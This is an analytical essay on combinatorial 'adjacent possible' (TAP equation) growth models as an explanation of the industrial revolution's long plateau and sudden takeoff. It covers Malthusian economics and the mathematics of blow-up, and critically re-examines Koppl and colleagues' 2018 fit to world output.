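# Combinatorial growth models as an explanation of the industrial revolution: long plateau, sudden takeoff, and what they imply for AI

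## What about the industrial revolution needs explaining?

The industrial revolution was a wave of technical and organisational change that began in Britain in the eighteenth century and turned an economy of farms and craft workshops into one of commerce and factories. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, which pumped water out of mines, dates from 1712, James Hargreaves's spinning jenny from 1764, and James Watt's patent for a better steam engine from 1769. Earlier centuries had inventions, but techniques changed slowly as one generation taught them to the next. CORE Econ's *The continuous technological revolution*, a chapter of an economics textbook, dates the break from this pattern to the industrial revolution, when the hours of work needed to make most products began to fall with each generation.

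Modern humans appeared perhaps 200,000 years ago, and for nearly all the time since, their incomes changed very little. Then, within about two centuries, average income rose more than tenfold. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) say the central question of social science is why incomes stagnated for so long and then suddenly took off.

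In combinatorial growth models, people make new things by modifying or combining existing ones, so each new thing increases the number of combinations left to try. Growth is slow for a very long time and then accelerates suddenly, even though the process itself hasn't changed.

Models built on this idea are called combinatorial growth models. The best known is the TAP equation, named after the biologist Stuart Kauffman's "theory of the adjacent possible". The adjacent possible is everything that people could make next from what exists now. Koppl and his co-authors, including Kauffman, call their explanation deflationary because it undercuts theories that credit the takeoff to something special about England. In their view, it might have happened in another place or at another time. Koppl attributes it to "slow, grinding probability taking its own sweet time" (quoted in ProSocial World's *Technological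 Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene*, 2025). Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues still hold, in *Explaining Technology* (2023), that the explosion was inevitable once the process had begun. If so, a similar process might cause another explosion, which is why these models matter to arguments about artificial intelligence.

### Income before and after 1800

The income figures come from the Maddison Project, which continues the economist Angus Maddison's work of estimating output for centuries when nobody measured it. Koppl and colleagues use them to put world output per head at between about 450 and 700 dollars a year before industrialisation (in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries). It was about 870 dollars in 1870 and over 7,600 in 2008, or 11 to 17 times the pre-industrial level. In the richer countries it had reached 20,000 to 30,000 by 2008.

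Growth took off at different times in different countries. CORE Econ's *History's hockey stick* dates its start to about 1650 in Britain, about 1870 in Japan, and the second half of the twentieth century in China and India. The change was gradual in Britain and abrupt in Japan. Even in Britain, growth would not have looked explosive to anyone alive at the time. Output per head rose by roughly half in more than a century, from about $2,600 in Newcomen's day to $3,500 around 1800 and not quite $4,000 in 1830, in 2011 dollars. Wages lagged behind output. The economic historian Gregory Clark's *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* finds that English real wages did not rise between 1770 and 1817, and that lasting gains began only in the 1820s.

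Historians dispute how flat the early part of the record was. Even if it was flat, technology could still have been improving.

### Why better technology once meant more people

According to *The World Economy*, the OECD Development Centre's summary of Maddison's results, income per head rose by about 50 per cent between 1000 and 1820, while population rose fourfold. Total output therefore grew about sixfold, and most of the increase went to feeding extra people.

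The standard explanation for this goes back to Thomas Malthus, who published it in 1798, in the middle of the industrial revolution. In a Malthusian economy, population grows when output does, so income per head stays near a fixed level. Clark derives this from three assumptions: birth rates rise as living standards improve, death rates fall as they improve, and living standards fall as population grows. The third assumption follows from the fixed supply of land, since a second worker on a farm adds less to the harvest than the first did.

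CORE Econ's *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick* gives the example of an economy with 1,500 farmers, each producing 500 kg of grain, which is just enough to keep their number constant. A better plough raises output to 600 kg each. The farmers are better off and more of their children survive, so more people work the same land and output per farmer falls. The population stops growing at 2,100 farmers, when output is back to 500 kg each. The total harvest is then 40 per cent larger than before the new plough, but the farmers are no richer.

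The algebra is short. In the model that Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, set out, income per worker is

y = (AX/L)^α

where A is the level of technology, X the amount of land, L the number of workers, and α a number between 0 and 1. Parents spend a fixed share γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ to raise, so each adult has γy/ρ surviving children. Population is constant when that number equals one, which happens when y = ρ/γ. Technology does not appear in this expression. It does appear in the expression for population, L = (γ/ρ)^(1/α) · AX, so doubling A doubles the number of people and leaves their income where it was.

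If technology improves steadily rather than just once, with A growing by 1 per cent every generation, population eventually grows by 1 per cent per generation too. That requires 1.01 surviving children per adult, and therefore an income 1 per cent above its old level of ρ/γ. Income stays at this new level for as long as the steady progress continues. In this model, income keeps rising only if progress keeps getting faster or parents stop using extra income to have more children.

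Subsistence income, in this sense, is the income at which births equal deaths, and it need not mean hunger. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, yet by Clark's figures an unskilled farm labourer's daily wage could buy eighteen pounds of wheat around 1400 and only nine around 1650. Both wages were well above the two pounds a day that would have kept the labourer fit for work.

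England after the Black Death is the classic example of an economy behaving like this. In the 1340s it had about 4.4 million people and a wage index of 62, in a series reproduced by CORE Econ that sets the 1860s wage at 100. By the 1490s plague had helped to cut the population to 2.3 million, and the wage index had risen to 96. By the 1610s the population had recovered to 4.7 million and the index had fallen to 57. In the 1860s England had nearly 20 million people and higher wages than at any earlier point in the series, a very clear sign that it had escaped this pattern.

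Ashraf and Galor tested Malthus's theory across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Since a large population might itself cause better technology, they needed a source of technical advantage that population had not produced. They used the date at which each region took up farming, which they traced to the number of wild plants and animals there that people could domesticate. Regions with better technology had markedly denser populations. The estimated effects on income per head were about a tenth as large as those on population density, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Malthus would have predicted both results, but income figures for such early dates are rough, so the missing effect on income is weaker evidence than the effect on population.

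None of this explains why technology improved so slowly. The economist Brad DeLong, in *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*, puts technical progress before 1500 at about 5 per cent a century, slow enough for population growth of 10 per cent a century to cancel it. If progress had been much faster, births could not have kept up. Koppl and colleagues accept the Malthusian account of flat incomes, and use their combinatorial model to argue that technology improved slowly because there were few things to combine. They argue that technology eventually grew too fast for population growth to cancel the gains. They do not claim to explain the demographic transition, the later fall in birth rates that broke the link between more output and more people.

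### Doubling times and the shape of a graph

"Explosion" and "takeoff" can refer to either exponential or hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. Dividing 70 by the annual percentage rate gives the approximate doubling time in years, as CORE Econ's *Measuring economic growth* explains, so a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to the level of the quantity, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table compares two quantities that both take 1,000 years to double for the first time.

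| Doubling | Exponential: years it takes | Exponential: years elapsed | Hyperbolic: years it takes | Hyperbolic: years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 to 4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 4 to 8 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 1,750 |
| 8 to 16 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 125 | 1,875 |
| 16 to 32 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 62.5 | 1,937.5 |

The exponential quantity keeps doubling at the same interval forever. The hyperbolic one reaches infinity at year 2,000, because infinitely many doublings fit in before that date. Reaching infinity in finite time is called a blow-up. No real economy can become infinite, so the equation presumably stops applying at some earlier date.

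On a graph with a linear scale, steady exponential growth is hard to tell apart from a long plateau followed by a sudden takeoff. A quantity that grows at exactly 1 per cent a year for 1,000 years ends up about 21,000 times as large as it began, but in year 700 it has reached only 5 per cent of its final height. Anyone looking at the graph would see seven flat centuries and then a sharp rise, and might look for a cause around year 700, although the growth rate never changed. If the graph ended at year 500, the rise would seem to start around year 200. At this growth rate, the takeoff always seems to begin about 300 years before the graph ends.

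The remedy is a logarithmic axis (CORE Econ calls it a ratio scale), on which equal vertical distances represent equal percentage changes. Any exponential becomes a straight line, and a line that bends upwards means that the growth rate has risen. The same check works without a graph. MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?*, a University of Maryland teaching page, suggests comparing the factors by which a quantity multiplies over successive equal intervals. The growth rate is rising if those factors increase.

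World income per head passes this check. It rose by 50 per cent between 1000 and 1820, a factor of about 1.05 per century. From 1820 to 2020, it rose by 1,271 per cent, a factor of about 3.7 per century, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). The takeoff is therefore real, although many popular graphs of it would look much the same without one because of how their axes are scaled.

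The shape of the graph also depends on which quantity is plotted. On the OECD summary's figures, world population grew by a sixth in the first millennium and income per head did not grow at all, so total output grew by less than 2 per cent a century. Between 1000 and 1820, total output grew by about 24 per cent a century. Growth in total output therefore sped up well before 1820, while income per head barely moved. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, finds a similar pattern over a longer span. Each time the world economy doubled, the amount it added per year rose by a factor of roughly 2.8 to 3.4. Exponential growth would give a factor of 2 and hyperbolic growth a factor of 4, so the record lies between them.

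A logarithmic graph can rule out a single exponential, but it is less good at distinguishing the alternatives. A combinatorial explosion and a hyperbola both curve upwards on it. With data this sparse, two straight lines that meet at a corner might also appear to curve upwards, and a corner is roughly what we would expect if something new had happened in the eighteenth century.

### Four things to explain

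People who disagree about the causes of the industrial revolution are often explaining different things. It helps to separate four questions: why growth was slow for so long, why it accelerated, why that happened when and where it did, and why growth was steady afterwards.

Growth was slow for nearly all of human history, and a theory about English law after 1688 cannot explain why. Then the growth rate itself rose. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, treat the long slow period and the acceleration as the main features of technological history and offer a model that produces both.

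Koppl and colleagues argue that it was largely an accident that the takeoff happened in Britain around 1800. Whether this weakens a rival theory depends on what that theory is meant to explain. Someone who thinks Britain's institutions explain why it industrialised before France can still agree that a takeoff was bound to happen somewhere. Koppl and colleagues mainly disagree with people who think there would have been no takeoff at all without those institutions.

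Steady growth is the easiest of the four to overlook. Countries that have taken off have tended to grow by an average of about 2 per cent a year or somewhat more, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which growth feeds on itself, because hyperbolic growth that reaches 2 per cent a year keeps accelerating to 4 per cent.

The main rivals to the combinatorial explanation fall into four families:

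- Institutions: England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 brought in rules that protected property and favoured trade.
- Culture and science: Calvinism, a new respect for commerce or the habits of experimental science made people readier to invent and invest.
- Wages and coal: British labour was expensive and British coal cheap, so machines that burned coal to save labour paid their way there first.
- Population: more people have more ideas, and better technology then feeds more people.

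The first three accounts mostly explain why the industrial revolution happened when and where it did. The population account, like the combinatorial one, describes a general process that doesn't depend on anything special happening in Britain, so it is a direct alternative to the combinatorial explanation of why growth was slow for so long and then accelerated.

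## How does combining existing things produce a plateau and then an explosion?

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that most inventions recombine or modify things that a culture already has. He thought the size of this existing stock mattered more than talent or demand. He took talent to be roughly constant, and thought demand mostly decides what people do with an invention once it exists. When the stock is large enough to allow an invention, someone makes it, and often several people do at about the same time, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did with the telephone in 1876. According to *William Fielding Ogburn*, an obituary from the Society for the History of Technology, he expected the stock to grow roughly exponentially, because a larger stock offers more combinations.

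If that reasoning is right, the stock grows faster than exponentially. A stock grows exponentially when each item leads to new ones at a constant rate. But the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of items. Ten items make 45 pairs and 20 items make 190, so doubling the items roughly quadruples the pairs.

The economist W. Brian Arthur revived the idea in 2009 and illustrated it with the triode, a vacuum tube with three electrodes. According to his *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, Lee de Forest built it in the early 1900s hoping to amplify radio signals, but it didn't. In 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, got it to amplify by combining it with other circuit parts. A slightly different arrangement produced pure radio waves, which made modern transmitters and receivers possible. Another arrangement made the triode act as a switch, and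 engineers combined switches into logic circuits and then into early computers.

Arthur and a colleague, Wolfgang Polak, also tested the process on a computer. They began with one very simple logic circuit and had the computer wire copies of it together at random. Whenever a result met one of the needs on a list, such as adding two numbers, it became a part for later combinations. Most results were useless, but some simple useful circuits appeared after a few hundred steps, and after about a quarter of a million the computer had produced an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. Arthur reports in *Where Darwin doesn't fit* that the complicated circuits never appeared when they took the simpler needs off the list. Random tinkering can therefore build complicated things if there are useful things to make along the way. This supports the mechanism but isn't evidence that invention speeds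 up.

Kauffman (2003), in *The Adjacent Possible*, suggested that living things keep expanding into the adjacent possible, which increases the variety of what can happen next. Five years later, Kauffman, Thurner and Hanel applied the idea to economies in *The Evolving Web of Future Wealth*. For example, a firm that invented the television remote control in 1910 would have wasted its money, because there were no televisions. In their model, only some pairs of goods, chosen at random, can produce a third good. Invention gradually stops if an economy starts with fewer than a critical number of goods, but if it starts with more, nearly every possible good appears within a few generations. The TAP equation, which came ten years later, has no such threshold.

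### The TAP equation

In the form that includes losses, the equation is

M(t+1) = (1 − μ)·M(t) + α₁·C(M,1) + α₂·C(M,2) + α₃·C(M,3) + …

M(t) is the number of different kinds of item that exist at step t, so a million identical hammers count as one. A step can be any length of time.

C(M,i) is the number of groups of i items that can be picked from M items. Ten items form 10 groups of one, 45 pairs, 120 triples and 210 groups of four, and 1,023 groups of all sizes. An eleventh item raises the total to 2,047, because each of the old groups can now appear with or without it, and it also forms a group by itself.

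A group of one stands for modifying a single thing, as toolmakers did when they improved the hand axe. Groups of two or more stand for combining things. Koppl and colleagues give the example of the aeroplane, which combined a glider with an internal combustion engine. A stone axe needs a group of three, because its makers tied a hand axe to a stick with string (an example from Wim Hordijk's website Worldwide Wanderings).

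α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on are success rates. α₂ is the chance that a given pair yields a useful new item in one step. It covers both the chance that someone tries the combination and the chance that it works. The rates fall as groups get larger, since a useful combination of five things is harder to find than a useful combination of two. Koppl and colleagues set the rate to zero for groups of more than four. They also count only goods that are worth more than whatever people give up to make them.

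μ is the loss rate, the share of items that disappear at each step, as horse-drawn buggies largely did after the car arrived. Koppl and colleagues have no separate loss rate. They treat their equation as describing the net increase in the variety of goods.

The most questionable assumption is that success rates stay fixed as the stock grows. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each combination has the same chance of success per step as it would if only ten items existed. But people have to try these combinations, and the equation doesn't account for how many people are available to do so. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2023) mentions a version limited by the number of inventors as future work. The economist Martin Weitzman had already included a limit on testing ideas in an older model of recombination.

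Items in the equation are also interchangeable, so the triode counts the same as the hula hoop, although the triode led to radio and computing. This may matter less than it seems, because even identical items can differ greatly in how many later items descend from them. In a simulation where all items were alike, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman traced the descendants of each one and found something close to a power law, in which most items had few descendants and a few had a great many. Only luck and early arrival can explain the difference.

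### Why the waits add up to a finite time

Taken literally, the equation produces fractions of inventions, with 10 items becoming 10.1 and then 10.2. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman replaced it with a random process in which whole items arrive one at a time. Each group has a small chance of producing a new item in each short interval. With n items in existence, new ones arrive at the rate

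λ(n) = α₁·C(n,1) + α₂·C(n,2) + α₃·C(n,3) + …

and the expected wait for the next one is 1/λ(n). If nothing is ever lost, the expected time to blow-up is the sum of the expected waits for each new item in turn: 1/λ(n) for the starting number, plus 1/λ(n+1), and so on forever.

Infinitely many waits between new items can add up to a finite time if the waits shrink fast enough. Suppose first that people can only modify single items. With n items, new ones arrive at a rate proportional to n, so the wait for the next one is proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no limit, so the number of items grows exponentially but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

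Now suppose people can only combine pairs, each pair produces a new item at an average rate of one per step, and there are two items at the start. Two items make one pair, so the expected wait for the third item is one step. Three items make three pairs, so the next expected wait is a third of a step, and the one after that is a sixth. The series 1 + 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 + … adds up to 2, so the expected time to reach infinitely many items is two steps, and half of it is spent waiting for the first new item.

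Steel and colleagues prove more generally that, if nothing is lost, the number of things becomes infinite in finite time with probability one. This requires that groups of some size, two or more, can combine to produce something new, and that the starting stock contains at least one such group. Pairs are enough, though allowing larger groups makes the explosion happen sooner.

### A worked example

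Steel and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a stock of 10 items and no losses. They set the success rate for a given set of i items to αᵢ = P·αⁱ, with α = 0.01 and P = 1. On average, modifying a given item succeeds once in 100 steps, combining a given pair once in 10,000, and combining a given triple once in a million.

By the binomial theorem, the sum over groups under this rule is λ(n) = P·((1 + α)ⁿ − 1), so the expected wait at n items is 1/(1.01ⁿ − 1) steps. Adding the waits from n = 10 onwards gives an expected 241.7 steps to blow-up.

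| Items | Expected wait for the next item (steps) | Expected steps left until blow-up | Growth per step | New items that come from modifying one thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.56 | 241.7 | 1.0% | 96% |
| 20 | 4.54 | 174.4 | 1.1% | 91% |
| 50 | 1.55 | 94.9 | 1.3% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.59 | 46.7 | 1.7% | 59% |
| 200 | 0.16 | 14.9 | 3.2% | 32% |

The first doubling, from 10 items to 20, takes about 67 steps, more than a quarter of the total. Growth from 100 items to infinity takes only the last 47 or so steps. On a graph with a linear scale, this looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden takeoff.

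The plateau is less flat than it looks. The first three doublings take 67, 61 and 52 steps, and the next three take 38, 19 and 4. A quantity growing at a constant 1 per cent per step would double about every 70 steps, so the early growth is very nearly ordinary exponential growth. The last column of the table shows why. With so few items, there are hardly any combinations to try, and almost everything new is a modification of one existing thing.

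If people could not modify single items, the expected time to blow-up in the same example would be roughly 2,000 steps rather than 242, about eight times as long. The first doubling would take about 1,130 steps, the second about 500 and the third a little over 200, which is close to hyperbolic growth. The plateau would be nearly flat, unlike the one in the original example, with growth of about 0.05 per cent per step at the start. Koppl and colleagues include single-item changes. Cortês and colleagues leave them out of most of their work, but also study a variant in which these changes dominate early on and the plateau becomes a phase of exponential growth.

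The process is random, so the time to blow-up varies from run to run. In this example its standard deviation is 27.8 steps, or 11.5 per cent of the expected time, not the 12.26 steps the paper gives. The waits are independent, so their variances add up, and the first two waits alone give a standard deviation of 12.9. The error comes from leaving out the multipliers of 2, 3, 4 and so on in front of the later terms in the paper's series for the variance, which gives exactly 12.26.

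Steel and colleagues also ran ten simulations, allowing groups of up to four items and stopping at 5,000 items. These took about 250 steps on average, close to the theoretical 241.7. Their standard deviation was 11.2, which presumably seemed to confirm the printed figure. Ten runs would rarely vary so little if the true standard deviation is 27.8, but a smaller value would contradict the theorem.

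With the corrected figure, the timing of a takeoff depends more on luck than the paper suggests. About 60 per cent of the variance comes from the first ten new items, when each wait is long and a single lucky invention can save many steps. A smaller starting stock makes the timing even more uncertain. In the example that starts with two items and combines only pairs, the standard deviation is more than half of the expected time.

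### What losses do

Once items can disappear as well as arrive, an explosion is no longer certain. Steel and colleagues prove that the process then either explodes or loses every item. It can't stay at a steady level forever, because random fluctuations will eventually either wipe out a small stock or carry it to a size at which new items arrive much faster than old ones vanish.

They repeated the ten simulations, giving each item a 1 per cent chance of disappearing per step. Three runs died out and seven exploded. Ten runs are a small sample, and in their continuous-time model the exact chance of dying out is about 49 per cent. That chance is high because gains and losses nearly cancel at the start, when ten items produce an average of 0.105 new ones per step and lose an average of 0.1. Growth depends almost entirely on luck until the stock is large enough for combinations to matter. In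 the simulations, runs that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterwards.

The chance of dying out falls quickly if the initial stock is larger or the loss rate is lower. It falls to about one in six with 20 initial items instead of 10, and to below one in a thousand with 10 items and half the loss rate.

Koppl and colleagues write that takeoff will occur "with probability one" however low P is. This is true in their model only because they assume that the net increase in goods can never be negative, which rules out the one thing that could have prevented takeoff. How much this assumption matters depends on the starting date. In 1700, there was no serious chance that every technology in the world would vanish. But Steel and colleagues put the number of different stone tools 2.6 million years ago at perhaps a dozen, and a stock that small would have been much more likely to disappear.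 We can infer little about the odds from the fact that technology survived, because if it hadn't, nobody would be here to study its history.

The loss of old techniques could hold back growth for a very long time only if losses matched gains almost exactly, and in the random version of the equation chance would soon upset that balance. Cortês and colleagues tested the effect of losses in the non-random version. They started with two items and gave groups of every size from two upwards a success rate of 0.01. Without losses, blow-up came after 85 steps. The critical loss rate, above which the stock shrinks to nothing, was 0.005. A loss rate of 0.004 delayed the blow-up to step 167, 0.0049 to step 327, 0.00499 to step 504, and 0.004999 to step 686. Each tenfold reduction in the gap between the loss rate and the critical rate therefore added fewer than 200 steps.

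### What sets the length of the plateau

Cortês and colleagues worked out how long the plateau lasts without losses. They began with the simplest case, in which groups of every size have the same success rate α. The expected number of steps needed to add one item is then

1 / (α·(2^M − M − 1))

where the bracket is the number of groups of two or more. One new item at least doubles the number of groups, so the next wait is at most half as long, the one after that at most a quarter, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, blow-up should come within about twice the time that it takes to add the first item.

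For 10 items and α = 0.0001, this estimate and the numerical solution are both 20 steps. For 2 items with the same α, the estimate is 20,000 steps but the numerical solution took 7,800, so the formula is a loose upper limit when there are very few items. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) has a similar result for a continuous-time version of the equation: each extra item at the start halves the time to blow-up.

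Equal success rates are not very plausible, because they imply that a random combination of thirty objects is as likely to be useful as a random pair. When every possible combination succeeds (α = 1), a stock of 2 items grows to 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸.

In the more realistic case, each additional member of a group divides the success rate by some number a. Pairs then do nearly all the work as long as the stock is much smaller than a. Cortês and colleagues give the time to blow-up as roughly a/(α(M₀ − 1)), where M₀ is the number of items at the start, but they seem to have lost a factor of 2. They estimate it as M₀ times the wait for the first new item, and that wait is 2a/(αM₀(M₀ − 1)), so the answer should be

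2a / (α(M₀ − 1))

The paper's own numerical results are closer to the doubled formula than to the printed one, except when the stock is very small. With α = 1, 10 items and a = 1,000, the printed formula gives 111 steps, the doubled formula gives 222, and the numerical solution took 216. With 100 items and a = 10,000, the corresponding figures are 101, 202 and 206.

In this case, making combinations ten times harder makes the plateau ten times longer but doesn't prevent the explosion. A larger starting stock shortens the plateau, but much less than when all success rates are equal. Going from 10 items to 11 cuts the time by a tenth rather than by half.

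### Which features depend on the chosen numbers

Some of this behaviour follows from the mechanism itself. If pairs of existing things combine successfully at a fixed rate and losses are negligible, growth must speed up, even if people don't change how they invent. No choice of success rates will make growth settle at a steady percentage rate, as it has in the world's leading economies. A disproportionate share of the time also passes while there are few things to combine.

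The length of the plateau depends on P, which multiplies every success rate. Halving P doubles every wait and makes the whole curve twice as long. The equation also doesn't fix how many years a step lasts. The modeller therefore sets the date of the takeoff, and can choose a value of P that puts it in 1800 or one that puts it in the year 18,000.

A long plateau that is certain to end also requires unlimited retries, or something with the same effect. In the TAP equation, a pair that has failed a thousand times is as likely to succeed at the next step as it ever was, and a pair that has succeeded can succeed again. This is why the equation has no threshold of the kind that Kauffman and colleagues found in 2008, where a pair either made something or didn't. Suppose that each group in the worked example had just one chance. The 10 original items would then yield only about 0.1 new items on average,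 and nine times out of ten there would be no new item and the plateau would last forever. Unlimited retries are a fairly reasonable assumption, since later generations try old combinations with better skill or for new purposes.

The numbers in the worked example were chosen for convenience, and they fit history poorly. Koppl and colleagues date the first tools assembled from several parts to about 300,000 years ago. If the example's 242 steps covered that time, each would last about 1,240 years. Two centuries before the blow-up, there would be only about 650 kinds of item in the world, whereas Steel and colleagues estimate that Mesopotamia already had thousands of kinds of tool 5,000 years ago. They meant the example to illustrate a theorem, and other success rates might well fit better. The combinatorial mechanism can produce a plateau followed by an explosion, but whether it can reproduce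 the historical record depends on numbers, such as the success rates, that have to be estimated separately.

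## How well does the model fit two thousand years of world output?

In 2018 Koppl and colleagues looked for parameter values that would make the TAP equation match world output from AD 1 to 2015. According to ProSocial World, Abigail Devereaux, one of the four authors, put the equation inside a standard growth model and adjusted the parameters until the match was almost perfect. Kauffman responded that "TAP fits the data".

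### The 2018 fit

In the growth model, world output depends on technology, capital and people:

Y = M · K^β · L^(1 − β)

Y is world output, K is the value of everything people use to produce it, and L is the population, with everyone counted as a worker. M is the number of kinds of goods and stands for technology, so doubling the variety of goods doubles what the same people and capital can produce. At each step, people save a quarter of output and add it to the capital stock, while 6 per cent of the existing capital wears out. M grows by the TAP equation, with groups of at most four goods. The success rate for a group of i goods is

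P / (iθ)^ρ

with P at about 0.0006, θ at 6 and ρ at 2.

The model needs nine numbers. Two are data for AD 1: output of $183 billion (in 2011 dollars) and a population of 170 million. Three are conventional values from economics: β = 1/3, a saving rate of 0.25 and a depreciation rate of 0.06. The other four are P, θ, ρ and the number of goods in AD 1, which is 50 in some runs and 88 in another. One of these four is redundant. Doubling θ has exactly the same effect as dividing P by four, so θ and P cannot be estimated separately from any data.

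Koppl and colleagues took population from historical estimates instead of having the model produce it, and those estimates supply much of the curve's shape. Between AD 1 and 2015, population rose by a factor of over 40 and output per head by a factor of 11 to 17, so on a logarithmic scale population accounts for about 60 per cent of the rise in total output. Even if M had stayed at 50, the model would have produced a plateau and a takeoff, because population took about 1,800 years to grow sixfold and then about 200 years to grow sevenfold.

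Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman reply in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* that population growth can't be the whole explanation, because output per head has much the same shape as total output. They are right, but this makes output per head the better test, and the 2018 paper compares the model only with total output.

The fitted model also leaves out the Malthusian mechanism that Koppl and colleagues use to explain why incomes stayed flat. Their production function has no land, so doubling both people and capital doubles output, and extra people don't make anyone poorer. Any increase in M then raises income per head, and incomes can stay flat only if technology does too. The calculation therefore tests a different explanation of flat incomes from the one in the text.

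### Do the printed numbers give the printed curve?

The model takes off far too early to fit two thousand years of world output, at least if each step is a year. With 50 goods, there are 50 single items, 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 groups of four. Multiplying each count by its success rate and adding the results gives 0.28 new goods in the first step. Starting at that pace, the explosion comes after about 65 steps, not 2,015.

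| Goods in AD 1 | New goods in the first step | Steps until M explodes | P that would put the explosion around 2015, with yearly steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | about 65 | 0.000018 |
| 88 | 2.65 | about 15 | 0.0000033 |

The paper doesn't give the length of a step. As Cortês and colleagues point out, changing the success rate is nearly equivalent to changing the length of a step, so steps of about 31 years would put the explosion at the right time for 50 goods. According to the caption of the paper's graph of M, the time axis is "scaled" from 0 to 2015, which may reflect a similar adjustment. But the saving and depreciation rates are typical yearly values. If 6 per cent of capital wore out every 31 years, it would take about 350 years to lose half its value.

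No single step length makes the model fit with both starting values, because a run that starts with 88 goods explodes in less than a quarter of the steps needed by a run that starts with 50. Perhaps each run had its own P, but the two values would have to differ by a factor of more than five, and the paper gives only one. The economist Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, quotes the same P, θ and ρ from the 2023 book *Explaining Technology* and objects that P looks very low. With yearly steps and 50 starting goods, however, P is about 34 times too high to fit the data.

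A smaller problem is that, with 50 goods, the model's capital shrinks from the start. The paper lists no starting capital stock, but the production function implies that it is worth 9.2 years of output in this case. At the first step, saving adds 0.25 years of output while depreciation removes 0.55. Koppl and colleagues say that capital should not shrink as output grows, which presumably explains why they also tried 50 goods with no depreciation and 88 goods with the usual 6 per cent. With 88 goods, the starting capital is only 1.7 years of output, and it grows.

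Anyone can reproduce the paper's plateau and the explosion that follows it, but reproducing its dates requires a different value of P or a step length the paper doesn't state.

### Does a corrected version fit?

If we lower P so that the explosion comes at about the right time, we can check the model against output per head with very little algebra.

In this version, 85 per cent of new goods come from groups of four at M = 50, and 92 per cent at M = 88. Modifying a single good accounts for only 0.3 per cent at M = 50. Because the number of groups of four is roughly proportional to M⁴, so is the rate at which M grows. This makes M roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the time left before blow-up. If capital keeps pace with output, output per head is proportional to M^1.5, and therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the time left.

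If blow-up comes in 2030, the time left was 1,030 years in AD 1000 and 210 years in 1820, so output per head should have risen by a factor of √(1030/210), or about 2.2, between those dates. Maddison's figures give about 1.5. Moving the blow-up to about 2476 would match this early rise, but output per head would then have grown by only about 18 per cent between 1820 and 2008. It actually rose more than eightfold between 1870 and 2008. With groups of at most four, the curve bends too gradually to match both periods.

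The model's mismatch with the data before 1820 is hard to see on a graph of total output. On a linear scale, everything before that date lies close to the axis, and on a logarithmic scale an error of 50 per cent is small beside a rise of several hundredfold. Because the figures for early centuries are rough, the mismatch is weaker evidence against the model than it would be with modern data, but a good fit to those centuries would also be weaker evidence for it.

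The model's plateau depends on limiting groups to four items. Larger groups would make the curve bend more sharply, but at the chosen success rates they would also make early growth too fast for a plateau. A group of four is only 16 times less likely to succeed than a single item, and there are thousands of times as many such groups. Allowing groups of five would make initial growth six times faster. With groups of any size, the equation would produce about 30 million new goods in the first step. The limit hardly matters in the worked example of Steel and colleagues, where each extra member makes success a hundred times less likely.

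### Why one curve can't identify the mechanism

Diamond calls the whole exercise curve fitting and says the 2023 book describes its good fit as "strong evidence in favor of the TAP model". The worse other explanations would have fitted, the stronger this evidence is.

Steel and colleagues mention an alternative that would explain the pattern equally well. New goods may always have appeared in proportion to the existing stock, with no combinatorial effect, at a rate that was low and constant until something outside the process raised it over 100 or 200 years. This would also produce a long plateau and a sudden takeoff. They suggest mass production, international travel and computing as possible causes of the increase in the rate.

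They answer that mass production and computing were combinations of earlier things, so the combinatorial model can include this explanation. But that only shows that the model is compatible with the outside causes. A historian who thinks cheap coal or secure property raised the rate of invention can agree that steam engines combine pistons with boilers and still deny that the number of available parts determined when growth sped up.

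Telling these accounts apart would require evidence on something other than output. For example, if variety drives invention, places or industries with more to combine should invent faster even when their wages, institutions and populations are similar. A single world curve doesn't allow this comparison. It also has only one takeoff, and P can always be chosen to match its date.

Very different processes can also produce the same smooth curve. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* notes that researchers have used TAP-type models for both world population and world output, and that the continuous version of the equation leads to hyperbolic expressions. In the 2018 version, where combinations of four account for most of the growth, M follows a simple power of the time left before blow-up. Any other theory that gave technology the same exponent would fit equally well, even if it didn't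 involve combination.

Koppl and colleagues fitted the success rates to all 2,015 years together, which left no separate period for testing the model's predictions. A stricter test would estimate the rates from one period and predict another, for example by using output before 1700 to predict the date of the takeoff.

### Patents and complexity

In *Explaining Technology*, Koppl and colleagues add two further tests. They say that the model explains patterns in US patent citations and the growing complexity of tools, as well as the pace of technological change. Together with the fit to world output, these make up what the book calls its "Tri-Data Result". (Cortês and colleagues describe the three subjects slightly differently, as output per head, the diversity of manufactured goods and patents.)

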